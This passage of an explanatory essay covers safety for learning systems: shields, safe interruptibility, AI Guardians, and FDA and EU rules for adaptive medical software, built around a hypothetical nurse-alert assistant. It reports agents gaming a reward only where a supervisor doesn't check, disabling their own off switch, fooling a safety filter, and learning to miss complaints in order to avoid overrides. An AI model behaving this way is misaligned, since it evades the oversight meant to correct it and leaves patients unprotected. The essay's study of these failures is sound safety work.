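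A fixed check could have blocked all 18,929 decisions, because each definition consists of measurements and doses that software can compare. But some of those decisions may have been right. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain, whose blood pressure doctors may deliberately keep unusually high. A penalty allows such exceptions, although the program may make the wrong ones. The AI Clinician also learned from stored records, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement would last if the program kept learning.

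In the nurse example, the makers could subtract 0.2 whenever the assistant stays silent after a complaint. Alerting would then be worthwhile if nurses answered more than 5 per cent of alerts, instead of 25 per cent. Subtracting 0.3 would make alerting worthwhile even if no nurse ever came. But if, with that penalty in place, the makers later raised the penalty for interrupting a nurse from 0.25 to 0.5, alerting would be worthwhile only if nurses answered more than 20 per cent of alerts, and a short-staffed ward could again lose its alerts.

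### A fixed rule that overrides the learner

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a stricter arrangement. A program called a shield intervenes only when an action could break a stated rule. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe. On the ward, if the learner chose to stay silent after a complaint, the shield could send an alert instead.

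A shield can also block an action because of what it could cause later. In one of the paper's examples, a learner controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Once open, the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to 2 litres a second. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more could fill the tank.

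This requires a model of what might happen next. The model can be rough, but it has to include everything that could really happen. If the valve can let in 3 litres a second and the model's maximum is 2, the tank may overflow even though the shield is working as designed.

A shield for the nurse alerts would need very little modelling, because the assistant can always send an alert. But the shield couldn't guarantee that a nurse would come. Alshiekh and colleagues' method produces a shield only if the system can obey the rule whatever happens around it, and the assistant can't make a busy nurse respond. The rule could instead require another action that the assistant controls, such as calling a supervisor if no one answers within ten minutes. If fixed code makes that call, a busy supervisor can't teach the assistant to stop making it.

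Recent papers on shields include *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), which covers guarantees that hold with a certain probability.

### What the assistant learns behind the rule

The assistant keeps learning while the rule overrides it. Suppose nurses answer 10 per cent of alerts, so the assistant rates alerting at −0.15 and silence at 0. It chooses silence, but the rule sends an alert, and the result updates the assistant's estimate for alerting. The makers must decide what happens to its estimate for silence, the action it chose.

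They could leave it alone. Alshiekh and colleagues also discuss punishing the unsafe choice or giving it the same reward as the action that replaced it. The table applies all three options to the ward, with a punishment of −0.5 and the usual learning rate of 0.1.

| What an override does to the estimate for silence | Estimate for alerting | Estimate for silence | What happens if the makers remove the rule |
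|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.15 | 0 | The assistant is silent at once |
| Moves it towards −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 after four overrides | The assistant sends alerts until a few in a row go unanswered |
| Moves it towards the alert's reward | −0.15 | About −0.15 | The assistant soon tries silence, earns 0 and stops alerting |

Punishment works best because after four overrides the assistant chooses alerts by itself. But three unanswered alerts in a row lower its estimate for alerting to about −0.18, and it chooses silence again. If the rule is still on, it overrides and punishes that choice. If the makers have removed the rule, silence gets a reward of 0 and the alerts soon stop.

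Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say the shield has to stay on after training. This could be easy to forget on a ward where the assistant has learned to send most alerts by itself, because the rule would rarely take effect and might look unnecessary.

### Learning to avoid the override

A system that plans ahead may also learn to avoid situations where people or rules override it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its makers consider the outdoor work more important.

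Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both value an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of a next action. Q-learning uses the best next action available, while Sarsa uses the one actually taken, even if someone else forced it on the system. Both usually give later rewards less weight, but the following example leaves this out.

Suppose the hospital assistant can either ask a patient how she feels or chat about the weather. Asking earns 0.05, because patients like it, and chatting earns 0. Half the time she is asked, she complains of pain, and the rule then forces an alert worth −0.15 on average.

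With Sarsa, asking is worth 0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.025, so the assistant learns to talk about the weather. With Q-learning, the best action after a complaint is silence, which the assistant rates at 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.05, so the assistant keeps asking even though the rule sends an alert after every complaint. Both versions always follow the rule, but the Sarsa version hears fewer complaints.

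Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions need not change what Q-learning eventually learns. They also show that Sarsa can have this property if its update uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one forced on it. The proofs require the system to keep trying every action in every situation, so the chance of an interruption can approach certainty only gradually. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise describes Q-learning as safely interruptible only if its exploration meets certain conditions.

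A rule that replaces silence every time does not meet this requirement. In the example, Q-learning works because the assistant's estimate for silence happens to be right. If that estimate had started at −0.3 and overrides left it unchanged, the assistant would never discover the mistake. It would treat the forced alert as its best action after a complaint, value asking at −0.025 and stop asking, as it does with Sarsa.

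In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested how several reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms respond to supervision. In one test, the system chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing the task as intended earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. If the system chose reality, a supervisor first checked how it would behave in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stopped the real task and the system lost 3 points. One time in ten, the system got the option it had not chosen.

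The table also includes evolution strategies, a method that searches for the policy that earns the most reward without analysing the policy's individual steps. The averages follow from the rules of the test.

| Algorithm | Option chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to, but the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
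| Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to, but the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task honestly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

A system that was honest everywhere and chose reality would average 1.8. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation, which was the only place the supervisor checked.

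Langlois and Everitt tested a version of Sarsa that learns about its own policy but makes its updates as if nobody had changed its actions. It ignored the supervisor just as Q-learning did. This shows that the difference does not depend, as earlier researchers had suspected, on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does.

Ignoring overrides can be unsafe. In another test, a system could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions were random. The system trained with Q-learning drank it because Q-learning ignored the effect on later actions. Systems trained with Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky, but in a third test they disabled their own off switch, while the Q-learning system did not.

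These were tiny artificial worlds, so the results may not carry over to a large neural network. Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether all algorithms can easily be made to ignore interruptions. One uncertain case they mention is policy search, which adjusts the policy directly. Cursor trains Tab with a method of this kind.

### When the assistant stops recognising complaints

If the part of the assistant that recognises complaints learns from the same rewards as the rest, a fixed rule can make that part less accurate. Each complaint it recognises leads to an alert with an average reward of −0.15, while each one it misses gives a reward of 0, so training favours missing complaints. The rule prevents the assistant from recognising a complaint and staying silent, which would at least leave a record, so it can avoid the loss only by failing to recognise the complaint.

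Langlois and Everitt cite a similar result from an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues. They used a trained filter to block a learning agent's unsafe actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

The makers can prevent this by locking the recogniser, or by training it only on examples that people have labelled. The recogniser may still miss a patient who says her chest feels tight, but nurses' responses will not make it miss more such patients. A bedside button doesn't need a recogniser, because the code can send an alert at every press, regardless of what the assistant has learned. But a patient who is confused or too weak to reach the button still depends on the assistant to understand her.

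### When every complaint produces an alert

Even a rule that works perfectly can overload the nurses, bringing back the alarm fatigue that learned filters were meant to reduce.

Suppose patients make 100 complaints a day, 10 of them urgent, and nurses have time for 40 visits. If all the alerts look alike, nurses will reach an average of 4 urgent patients. If a rule instead sends an immediate alert only when a patient rates the pain at 7 or more out of 10, it might select 30 complaints, including 9 of the urgent ones. Nurses can answer all 30 and still have 10 visits for the other 70 complaints. The narrower rule helps nurses reach more urgent patients, but someone with a dangerous condition who rates the pain at 5 has only a 1 in 7 chance of a visit.

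The makers could limit the assistant's decisions with a fixed rule. The code would record every complaint, report severe pain at once and report all other pain within two hours. The assistant could learn when nurses are most likely to respond and choose the best moment within those two hours. It might delay an alert from three in the morning until four, but it could not drop the alert.

Like shielding, such a rule interferes only when an action could break it. It also fits the Etzionis' view that controls should leave learning systems a great deal of freedom. But someone has to choose the pain threshold and the two-hour limit, and change them if they no longer suit the patients.

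### A minimum chance of an alert

Makers can also reduce the number of alerts by guaranteeing only a minimum chance of sending one. HeartSteps, a phone app for people with mildly high blood pressure, uses such a rule. Five times a day, it decides whether to suggest physical activity, and its reward depends on how many steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes a trial of the app with 91 users.

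In *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019), the app keeps the probability of sending a suggestion away from both 0 and 1. For one participant, the probability stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 even after the estimated benefit of a suggestion had fallen below zero. The limits were mainly meant to let researchers analyse the data afterwards, which is difficult if the app almost always does the same thing in a given situation. They also keep the app exploring, which is useful because suggestions in an earlier trial became less effective the longer people took part.

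HeartSteps also has a fixed rule that the app sends no suggestions when the sensors indicate that the user may be driving, whatever the app has learned.

Suppose the hospital assistant had to send an alert after every complaint with a probability of at least 20 per cent. If the ward hired new nurses who answered 60 per cent of alerts, each complaint would have a 12 per cent chance of leading to an answered alert. The first answer would take about 8 complaints on average, compared with 33 when the assistant explored 5 per cent of the time.

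But until the assistant changed its estimate, four complaints in five would go unreported. If a patient complained five times, there would be a 33 per cent chance that none reached a nurse. Leaving a walking suggestion partly to chance does little harm, but an unreported complaint of pain can be dangerous. On the ward, a minimum probability of alerting the nurse would be more suitable for mild pain, and a fixed rule for severe pain.

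### AI Guardians

The Etzionis propose a separate oversight system of AI Guardians, programs that check whether other AI programs still follow the law and their makers' instructions. Their essay in Communications of the ACM describes five kinds of Guardian. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the ward.

| Kind | The Etzionis' example | Possible use on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Finds out why one manufacturer's drones keep crashing | Finds out whether learning or a software fault stopped the alerts |
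| Auditor | Reviews the treatment decisions of intensive care software | Compares a month's complaints with the alerts |
| Monitor | Rides in a self-driving car and checks that it does not learn to speed from other cars | Checks for an alert after every complaint |
| Enforcer | Warns a military contractor about repeated hacking, then tells its clients | Warns the makers about missing alerts, then tells the hospital |
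| Ethics bot | Infers a person's moral preferences from past behaviour and guides that person's machines | Infers whether a patient wants staff to know about mild pain |

The Etzionis think this work needs AI because people cannot follow a learning system's changes as they happen or trace how it reached a decision. *Keeping AI Legal* adds that AI guardians would need far less time and money than human inspectors and would have no interests of their own.

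Guardians could also supervise the people who use a machine. Etzioni and Etzioni would generally let a user override a smart machine, but a guardian would step in if the user then did something dangerous. For example, a nurse could mute the assistant during an emergency, and the guardian could turn the alerts back on if she forgot to.

The Etzionis' comparison with a household circuit breaker fits some guardians better than others. A breaker is simple, and a person can trip it in an emergency. A monitor that compared alerts with an independent count of complaints could be almost as simple, like Cursor's check on Composer's edit rate.

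An interrogator's task is much harder than a circuit breaker's. A breaker only has to respond to excess current, but no single measurement shows why a neural network has changed its behaviour. Etzioni and Etzioni expect guardians to become smarter as the programs they oversee improve, which would make them less like circuit breakers. A guardian that becomes smarter by learning while in use can also drift.

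Suppose a guardian warns the ward manager whenever the assistant fails to report a complaint. The guardian learns from whether the manager acts on its warnings, with the same rewards as the assistant. If a busy manager starts acting on only one warning in ten, the guardian will stop warning after about a dozen warnings, as the assistant did with its alerts. The manager may then take the guardian's silence as a sign that the assistant is working. A second guardian watching the first would not help if it learned in the same way.

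A guardian that does not learn avoids this problem but may miss kinds of drift its makers did not foresee. The hospital could use both, with learned programs to investigate unusual changes and fixed code to count complaints and send warnings, which the manager would still have to read.

The Etzionis admit that they have no new answer to the question of who will guard the guardians. They want people to have the final say and every operational program and guardian to have an off switch. But an off switch is most useful when a machine is doing something harmful. The hospital assistant does harm by failing to send alerts, so staff may see no reason to turn it off. Turning it off would not restore the missing alerts, and patients would then need a call button or regular visits from nurses.

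## Medical-device rules for software that keeps changing

Even if a fixed rule protects one duty while the rest of a system keeps learning, someone must decide which other changes are acceptable. For medical devices, regulators make part of that decision under laws written for products that stay the same. The Congressional Research Service explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Makers can practically do this for a new version every two years, but not each time software changes overnight.

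### The American change plan

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the changes described in the plan without another application. FDA officials explained in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for the industry, that the section applies to all kinds of devices and that its use is optional.

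The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for AI should contain. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts. Neither edition is binding.

The plan begins with a list of planned modifications. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test, and none may take the device outside its intended use. The maker should state how often changes will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every copy of the device will change the same way.

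In a modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It must compare each new version with both the original device and the latest released version. If a new version fails for a reason connected with the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

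The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a bedside monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the monitor's model to give fewer false alarms. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers, but suppose the original model catches 90 per cent of unstable patients and the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points. A new version passes if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and the test shows that it still catches at least 88 per cent. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new application to claim this, because the plan did not include it.

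The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that makers limit what such updates can change. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning."

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified.

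They also looked for four elements in each plan: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They found all four for 72 per cent of the plans. The study concerns public reporting, so some of the missing elements may exist in the makers' unpublished documents.

Eglovitch does not say how many of the 43 plans allow automatic updates, so the count cannot show whether any authorised device learns continuously. Afdideh and colleagues report that even a change within an authorised plan requires controlled validation, which suggests that authorised devices that learn continuously are rare or do not yet exist.

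An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how makers use a plan in practice. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the new version could not do meaningfully worse than the previous one in any patient group tested. The maker periodically retrains the locked device and tests it before release.

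### A plan for the nurse assistant

If the FDA treated the Etzionis' assistant as a medical device and its makers wanted it to keep learning, their plan might include these changes.

| Planned change | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise more ways of describing pain | Must still recognise the complaints that the original recognised | Play recorded complaints to the original, latest and new versions |
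| Improve the wording of alerts | Must name the patient and give the pain score | Nurses check a sample of alerts |
| Choose when to report mild pain | Within two hours of the complaint | Measure the delay for each recorded complaint |

Nothing in this plan allows the assistant to report fewer complaints. A new version that did so would depart from the plan, and the makers would probably need a new application.

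The recorded complaints would reveal a falling alert rate. Clinicians could choose 150 recordings that all call for an alert, and the makers could count the alerts that each version sends. A version that misses 2 per cent of such complaints has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 150, so a version with a perfect score is unlikely to be missing much more than 2 per cent. The set would still need enough unusual complaints, because a version could catch all the common ones and miss a patient who says only that her chest feels tight.

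An accuracy test alone could miss the problem. Suppose the makers measure how well the assistant predicts whether a nurse will respond. When the ward is well staffed and nurses answer 60 per cent of alerts, an assistant that always predicts a response is right 60 per cent of the time. After the staff shortage, when nurses answer 10 per cent, an assistant that always predicts no response is right 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy has risen by 30 percentage points, even though it may have stopped sending alerts.

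The makers could describe the drift as an improvement. Their plan might promise fewer unnecessary alerts, like the FDA's example of fewer false alarms, and count an alert as unnecessary if no nurse responded. The test would then have the same flaw as the alarm filter's labels, and a version that ignored every complaint the nurses had been too busy to answer could get a perfect score. The FDA asks makers to justify the standard they use to decide the right answer for each case, and to explain any difference from the standard they used for the original device. A reviewer who pressed the makers on these points could expose the mistake.

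Tests before release are not enough if the assistant learns on the ward, because it could pass in the morning and stop alerting nurses that night after a dozen alerts go unanswered. Its limits would also have to be enforced while it runs. For example, patients could report complaints by pressing a button, and fixed code could check whether each press led to an alert. If fewer than 95 of the last 100 presses did, the code would restore the last tested version. If the code only stopped further learning, the assistant would stay silent. The FDA asks makers whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version.

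Ordinary safety reporting would probably miss this problem, because staff on the ward would not know about complaints that never reached them. Afdideh and colleagues also point out that the FDA's adverse-event database cannot capture a gradual loss of performance, because such a loss is not a reportable event. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA asked for public comments in September 2025 on ways to measure how AI devices perform in use. Congress has also ordered the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee that performance.

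### Small losses that add up

A series of updates can make a device much worse even if each one passes its test. Suppose a device catches 90 per cent of emergencies, and a new version passes if its rate is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. If every update loses one point, all of the first ten pass, and the device then catches 80 per cent. This would take ten years if the maker released one version a year, but could take only ten days if the software updated itself every night.

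Researchers call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. A new drug can be approved if it is not much worse than an existing one, and it may then become the standard for the next drug. The biostatisticians Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon simulated a stream of proposed updates in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021) and compared policies for approving them automatically. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that did not control the risk of error across the whole series of updates.

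They also designed two policies that did control bio-creep in the simulations, while still approving beneficial updates nearly as well. One limits the expected number of bad updates it approves, and the other limits their share of all approvals. These limits are guaranteed only if the patients and the source of the data stay the same, which a hospital cannot count on.

The risk of error has to be controlled across the whole series of tests because any one test can pass a bad update by chance. If an unacceptable update has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the maker tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Feng, Emerson and Simon used a method called alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of the permitted risk of error and each approval adds to what remains. This prevents a maker from getting a bad update through just by trying often enough.

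The FDA's advice to compare each version with the original would stop the steady slide from 90 to 80 per cent, because the second update would be two points below the original. Comparing each update with the version just before it protects improvements. If updates had raised the device from 90 to 95 per cent, a comparison with the original alone would allow the next update to lose all five points.

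These comparisons do not remove the effect of chance. Developers who try many versions on the same 150 complaints and keep the one with the best score may also choose a version that happens to suit those recordings. The FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Replacing some of the recordings before each test would help, but it would make the scores of different versions harder to compare.

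### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for systems that continue to learn after sale. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed these rules until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Under Article 15, makers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and take measures against any that remain. This fits the second half of the nurse example better than the first. Once the assistant is silent, its own output prevents it from learning that nurses have returned. But the silence begins because busy nurses do not respond, and it is less clear that this counts as a biased output influencing later input.

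Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes that the maker of a learning system defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. This exception works much like the American plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of these changes must be. If the assistant's makers wrote that it would "adapt its alerts to conditions on the ward," they might claim that learning to stay silent was a planned change. The limits in the table above would make that claim much harder to defend.

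Article 72 requires the maker to monitor the system after sale by systematically collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. For the assistant, these data would have to include complaints that led to no alert.

Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own test for when a change requires a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that this test does not correspond directly to the AI Act's, so a change permitted under one law may still need review under the other. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers to sell devices with a fixed model. The reform would add change plans to the Regulation, but these would cover only changes that makers can foresee when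 they apply, and makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee them.

This limitation is hard to avoid because a regulator can review a specific change in advance, but a plan broad enough to cover whatever the software may learn gives the regulator little to review. Under the FDA's guidance, however, more comprehensive testing may support a wider range of changes.

### Whether medical software should keep changing

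Hatherley and Sparrow argue that the debate about approving updates has neglected how they affect doctors and patients. Clinicians who trust a system too little may ignore an important alert, and those who trust it too much may stop looking for problems themselves. They can learn from experience how far to trust a system that stays the same, but an adaptive one may change faster than they can get used to it.

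Differences between sites make this harder. A nurse who works on two wards might be able to trust a screen with no alerts on one ward but not on the other, where the assistant has learned to stop alerting nurses. Hatherley and Sparrow acknowledge that clinicians who work at several hospitals already deal with differences in equipment and procedures, but they worry about the speed of change and the difficulty of finding out how a model reached its output.

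The FDA recommends that a device's labelling describe the current version, including changes made for a particular site. That would help the nurse if each version lasted for months, but much less if the assistant changed after every alert.

Consent is a problem mainly when software helps deliver treatment, as in robotic surgery. Hatherley and Sparrow note that doctors do not usually have to tell patients which technology informed a recommendation. But a patient who has a second treatment, at the same hospital or another, may face different risks from those she agreed to the first time, and the maker may not be able to say what they are. The nurse assistant does not treat anyone, so this argument applies to it less directly. Still, a patient who tells it about her pain has a strong reason to want to know if it no longer passes such messages on.

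Continued learning also gives people more ways to influence a system. Hatherley and Sparrow expect some clinicians to steer it by choosing what data they enter. Nurses who wanted a quieter ward could get one by leaving alerts unanswered, even if they didn't understand why this worked. An attacker who corrupted the training data could affect every later use of the system.

The main argument for allowing updates is that a locked model gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change, a point *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* also makes. Hatherley and Sparrow add that an adaptive system could adjust to one patient's body or to the patients of one hospital, including minorities who were rare in the original training data. Makers can get many of these benefits without letting the model learn unsupervised, by retraining it periodically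 and testing each version. However, retraining on patients whom the model has helped can itself reduce accuracy.

Another choice is whether to let each hospital's model learn separately or to train one model for all hospitals. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that with separate learning, one copy may stop improving while the others get better, so its patients receive worse care. Regulators might also have to monitor every copy. A single model avoids these problems, but it may perform only moderately well everywhere, or suit the largest group of patients at the expense of the rest.

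The FDA accepts local changes in principle and asks makers to explain which local conditions justify them. If many patients on a ward speak Turkish, the makers have a good reason to adapt how the assistant recognises complaints. A shortage of nurses may justify changing the order or timing of alerts, but patients' complaints are still just as important to report.
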